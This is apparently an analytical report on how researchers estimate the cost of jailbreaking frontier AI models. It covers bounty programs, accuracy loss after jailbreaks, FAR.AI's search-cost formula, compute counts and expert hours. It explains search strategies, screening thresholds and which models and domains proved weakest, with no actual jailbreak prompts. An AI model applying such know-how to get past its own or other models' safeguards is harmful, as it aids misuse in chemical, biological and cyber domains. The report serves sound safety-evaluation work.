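Outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone has claimed a reward. Participants are not allowed to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has already blocked, so silence could mean that nobody succeeded or that several people did. Success is possible. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every leading model it had tested.

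An unclaimed reward can also understate the difficulty. Participants in Anthropic's first test spent 3,000 hours, which at even $30 an hour would have been worth $90,000, six times the maximum reward. They were apparently working for interest or reputation as well as money. The hours that skilled people spend without success are therefore better evidence of difficulty than the size of the reward, and companies could publish that figure without revealing any jailbreak.

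A claimed reward is easier to interpret because it shows that at least one person could find a jailbreak and was willing to hand it over for that amount. Criminals might still have to pay more for the same jailbreak, since many researchers would refuse to sell to them at any price. Blocking it may not make the next one much more expensive. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested.

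### Jailbreaks that make a model worse

A jailbreak can get an answer out of a model and still be a bad purchase, because the answer may be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose. It is hard to grade instructions for a bomb, so the researchers trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology. They then used eight types of jailbreak to get answers, which they could easily check:

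jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The researchers counted only the questions that the model did not refuse. The worst jailbreak cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, normally got 94% of grade-school problems right, so a loss of about that size would leave it getting roughly 8% right. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. The jailbreaks that got past refusals most often were not consistently better or worse at preserving accuracy, and larger versions of Llama did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

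*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues against counting on these losses to limit misuse when safeguards fail. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions. Many of the jailbreaks came from professional testers and submissions to the company's reward program. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

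Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, by an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the safeguards on the three models that had them. Versions of this attack that were better at avoiding detection did not make the answers any worse.

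The 92% is the worst result for any jailbreak, while the 7.7% is an average over 28, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to. An attacker can choose the best jailbreak available, and both studies found some that do little damage to the model's performance. The studies disagree about whether more capable models lose less. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker Claude models often could not understand requests disguised by a jailbreak, while stronger ones could. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such pattern, possibly because they used older models and different jailbreaks.

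Even a small loss of accuracy matters for long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time completes the whole task 60% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy at each step by 7.7%, that falls to 27%. Zhu and colleagues found some sign of this in a preliminary test, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40% on a task that required it to act as an agent.

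Reports of jailbreak prices should therefore include a measure of how well the model works afterward, just as reports of account prices should include survival rates. If each attempt at a task costs $10 and the attacker can recognize a success, the completion rates in the example imply a cost of about $17 per success without the jailbreak and $37 with it. More capable models would narrow that gap if the trend that Zhu and colleagues found continues. Jailbreaks would then become more valuable to attackers, and their price could rise even if the safeguards stayed the same.

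## Calculated costs of finding a jailbreak

Researchers who cannot observe the price of a jailbreak can estimate the cost to jailbreak, which is what an attacker would spend to find one that works. They attack a model themselves, record how often they succeed and use that rate to estimate the cost. They can run the same test on several models, but different assumptions about how the attacker searches can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

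The most detailed calculation comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), which compared the safeguards of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How FAR.AI tested the models

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million candidate jailbreaks. A program picked 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 by hand.

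The researchers tried the candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful. Running every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million answers from the four models, so the test had three stages:

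| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A candidate that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. It did not have to work in the other four domains.

Three automated graders scored the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it helped with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The graders' results matched the team's own labels on 89% of a sample of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 24% of the harmful ones, including 33% of the harmful answers in biology.

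Those misses matter because the threshold is high. If the graders overlooked a third of the harmful answers from every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score 67% and fail. The miss rate probably varied between jailbreaks, since ten of the hand-picked candidates passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, strict grading may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four newer models.

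### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through the candidates one at a time. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and discards it if fewer than half succeed. A survivor gets 95 more attempts, and the search ends when a candidate has worked on at least 75% of all 103. In simplified form:

cost to jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

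Suppose that each attempt costs $0.05 and that 2% of candidates survive the first 8 attempts. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.02 × 95 = 9.9 attempts. If the attacker expects to try 100 candidates and the correction for near-duplicates is 1.5:

$0.05 × 9.9 × 100 × 1.5 ≈ $74

(All of these inputs are invented, apart from the 8 and the 95.)

The **price per attempt** is what the AI company charges for the tokens in the request and the answer. If the company halved its API prices, the cost to jailbreak would also halve, even if the safeguards stayed the same. An attacker who bought access from a relay at 10% of the official price would pay about $7 in the example instead of $74.

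**Attempts per candidate.** The 103 attempts come from a standard calculation of how large a sample has to be. The researchers wanted to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time:

attempts = ((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 103

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of accepting the weaker jailbreak, the 0.842 allows a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one, and the 0.10 is the difference between their success rates. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 75% one would take 441 attempts. Few criminals need this much certainty, since someone with three questions can stop at the first candidate that gets them answered.

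The short screening test saves a lot of money and rejects few good candidates. A candidate jailbreak that works 80% of the time passes the test 99% of the time, while one that works 20% of the time passes 6% of the time.

The number of candidates an attacker must try is the part of the formula that depends most directly on the safeguards. If 1% of candidates pass both tests, the attacker needs to try 100 on average.

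**Near-duplicates.** Ten working jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or ten versions of one. To measure this, the researchers compare the building blocks of each pair, ignoring any that all candidates share. Two jailbreaks made of four blocks each, with two in common, contain six different blocks, so their overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or a third. If all the working jailbreaks are equally reliable, the correction simplifies to:

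correction = 1 + (number of working jailbreaks − 1) × average overlap

Ten jailbreaks with an average overlap of a third give a correction of 4.

The correction for overlap is hard to justify, because an attacker who tries candidates in random order finds the first success just as soon, on average, whether or not the successes resemble each other. The correction also grows with the number of working jailbreaks, which produces odd results. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates work against one model and 100 of 1,000 against another, both with an average overlap of a third. The attacker needs about 100 tries to break the first model and 10 to break the second. The correction raises these figures to 400 and 340, so the second model appears to take only 15% fewer tries to break, even though it has ten times as many working jailbreaks.

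The correction makes more sense as a way to account for repairs. A company that blocks one jailbreak idea may block all of its variations at once, so ten versions of one idea are a smaller problem than ten different ideas.

### What the search found

Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

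FAR.AI's headline costs, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are simple averages and do not come from the formula above. Each is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and they imply total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none of the 1,500 candidates was universal in biology against Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to describe the $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested.

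The formula gives higher figures. This table shows them for the attacker who screens candidates first and for one who makes all 103 attempts with each:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |
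| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For cyberattacks, a jailbreak of Grok therefore cost $24 by simple average, $206 by the sequential method with screening and $954 without screening, all calculated from the same test results.

The ranking of the models is much more stable than the calculated costs. When Timm and colleagues varied the length and strictness of the screening test, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Gemini's was higher at every setting. Changing the 75% threshold and the other assumptions did not alter the order either.

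Cyberattacks were Grok's weakest domain by simple average, but by the sequential method, jailbreaks for them were the most expensive to find among the four domains where the researchers found any. The correction for near-duplicates may explain the difference, if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas. The choice of method would change which domain a company fixes first.

Expertise mattered more than any of these choices. Of the 500 hand-picked candidates, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. An attacker with the tester's list would need to try only one or two candidates on average. Testing two in full would cost about $10 at the invented price of five cents per attempt.

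The results also show how such a measure could track a defense over time. Ten hand-picked candidates were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, but none were universal against Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI had apparently improved its biology safeguards. In the other four domains, the newer model was at least as easy to jailbreak as the old one, a difference that a single price for "a Grok jailbreak" would have hidden.

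### When the search finds nothing

If no candidate works, there is nothing to divide by and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues report a lower bound instead. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible candidates would work. The chance of testing 1,000 at random and finding none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 1,000 failures, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying this by the cost of testing a candidate gives their lower bound of about $14,200.

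Timm and colleagues make the stronger claim that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker will have to spend at least that much. But the bound applies to average spending, and some lucky attackers will spend less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a working one among the first 100.

The bound also depends on how many candidates the researchers tested. If they had tested 10,000 and found nothing, it would have been about $142,000, and after 100 it would have been $1,420. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound because they went through the same test, so the test can't show which is harder to jailbreak.

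There is a further problem with the $14,200. It is the same for the attacker who screens candidates and the one who does not, although screening cut costs by 78–91% wherever the researchers found jailbreaks. The bound therefore seems to include all 103 attempts for every candidate. An attacker who gave up on each after 8 attempts would spend about a thirteenth as much, or $1,100. (The figure is also identical for all four models, which would be a strange coincidence if each reflected that model's own price per attempt.)

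This affects FAR.AI's best-known claim, that the cost of breaking the models varied by more than a hundredfold. It compares Grok's simple average of $58 with a bound calculated differently. With the sequential method and a bound of $1,100, the two stronger models would cost at least 2 to 11 times as much to break as the weaker ones, depending on the model and domain. The true gap could easily be a hundredfold or more, since 63 successes is very different from none, but the dollar figures do not establish it.

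### Attackers the leaderboard does not describe

The cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's collection of building blocks, its software and its graders. They leave out the attacker's own time and the work of creating these tools. Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing models but are not an absolute price for anyone without such tools. The launch post describes them as "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

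Other attackers could do much better than random search. The researchers excluded adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them for so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that did best in it.

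The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to Penligent, a security vendor that cites OpenAI's report on the model. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a more recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

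FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that is not on the leaderboard. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged, so the cost of finding one was close to zero. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. An attacker who can get equally good help from this model has little reason to spend $58 finding a jailbreak for Grok or $14,200 finding one for Claude.

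The graders also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because recent research indicates that jailbreaks don't make more capable models less accurate. That overstates the research, which found small losses of accuracy on science questions and larger ones on a long task.

### Newer models

FAR.AI planned to update the leaderboard with every major release. There seem to be no later results, although OpenAI and Google have both released newer models. In more recent tests, other organizations report how often attacks succeed, but not what they cost.

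Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts for the first and 18 for the second. These figures are for one success, but a universal jailbreak has to work repeatedly.

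On December 1, *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and answering harmless ones. FAR.AI's measure doesn't include harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would score very well on it.

### Computing operations

A success rate can hide large differences in effort. A test that allows ten attempts counts a model jailbroken on the first attempt the same as one jailbroken on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort by counting the computing operations an attack uses. The idea comes from cryptographers, who rate a code by the work needed to break it.

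Running a model takes roughly this many operations:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with three kinds of attack. The largest model in the study had about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers added up the operations used by the target model, any other model that helped with the attack and the model that judged the answers. They then measured how many operations an attack needed, on average, to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

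Two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 were almost equally vulnerable by success rate, but the larger one took more computation to jailbreak. Within ten tries, the attack that needed the least computation succeeded on 99% of requests to the version with 0.5 billion parameters and 94% of requests to the version with 7 billion. Succeeding on half of the requests took 8.2 trillion operations for the smaller version and 22.8 trillion for the larger, or 2.8 times as many.

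By the formula, a model with 14 times as many parameters uses 14 times as many operations to produce an answer of the same length. An attack can therefore take more computation on a larger model even if it succeeds after the same number of tries, so the 2.8-fold difference does not mean that the larger model's safeguards were 2.8 times as strong. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size offered little protection against attacks that take little computation.

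A comparison of attacks on a single model avoids this problem. All three attacks eventually succeeded on every request to a model without safety training, but the slowest needed 6.4 times as many operations as the fastest to succeed on half of them. A sensible attacker would switch attacks if a defense made only one of them harder, so the defense should be measured by the fewest operations that any successful attack needs.

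Safety training sometimes lowered the cost of finding a jailbreak. One version of Qwen3 had extra training against harmful requests in ordinary language. It resisted one attack better, but another attack, which requires access to the model's parameters, succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36% before the training. A cost based on a single attack could miss such a change or show it in the wrong direction.

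The published compute figures are hard to reconcile with the study's own formula. One verdict from the judge model, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, should take about 32 trillion operations, more than the 22.8 trillion reported for the whole attack on the larger Qwen2.5. The figures are better used for rough comparisons than for estimating how much compute an attack needs.

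The advantage of measuring cost in operations instead of dollars is that the figure does not change when an AI company changes its prices. But customers of a hosted model pay by the token, so operations are closer to a real expense for someone who runs the model on their own computers.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long skilled people need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, gives what appear to be the underlying figures, an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

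The time also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for some other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models' scores on standard capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This supports using hours as a measure of safeguards, since more capable models did not simply take longer to jailbreak.

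The most recent public figure is about six hours, the time the team took to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is slightly less than Davies's seven hours, but the two figures aren't evidence of a trend because they may involve different companies, requests and definitions of success.

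At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, ten minutes of work costs $33 and seven hours costs $1,400, which is a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for its strongest models. If the institute's experts can jailbreak those models in a working day, as they apparently did with versions of GPT-5.6, hiring an expert is much cheaper than searching at random.

The time needed to jailbreak the same model can vary widely from person to person. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 1,179 of the participants got past a safeguard, and they did so an average of 133 times each. An estimate in hours is therefore useful only if it specifies who did the work.

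The measured hours can also fall because testers improve. The Star describes the institute's team using its own software to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused a request. If better software halves the time testers need, the measured hours fall even though the model's protections have not changed. Attackers with similar software would also need less time, but other attackers would need as long as before.

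Each of the three units therefore has its own source of error:

| Unit | What it counts | What can change it when safeguards stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Fees for an automated search | The company's API prices |
| Computing operations | Calculations by the models involved | The size of the model |
| Expert hours | Time spent by skilled testers | Better software or more experienced testers |

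Researchers could reduce these errors by publishing the number of attempts alongside the cost. Anyone could then recalculate the cost at current prices and more easily tell a change in the number of attempts from a change in fees.

### Bans, repairs and the value of the answers

None of the three measures accounts for the company noticing the attack. Someone who sends hundreds of requests about explosives may lose their account, and FAR.AI's researchers sent several hundred thousand prompts in all. An ordinary customer repeating even a small part of that search would probably need replacement accounts.

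Replacing banned accounts could easily cost more than the search itself. The $74 in the earlier example pays for about 1,500 attempts at five cents each. If the company bans an account after 50 suspicious requests and a replacement costs $5, the attacker needs 30 accounts, which adds $150 and roughly triples the total. If every account has to pass an identity check and costs $30, the accounts add $900. A company could therefore make jailbreaks much more expensive to find without making its model refuse any more requests, and the published cost would stay the same.

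Detection also affects how long a jailbreak lasts. If the company blocks each one within a week, an attacker who needs constant access has to keep searching, which costs about $3,800 a year in the example. If nobody notices, the attacker pays $74 once. The attacker also risks prison, which no measure of fees, operations or hours includes.

The cost of finding a jailbreak also does not measure what it is worth. Ferreira (2026) describes a rating scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Two jailbreaks that each cost $200 to find could get very different grades if one produces a working attack on a company's network and the other produces advice already in a textbook.
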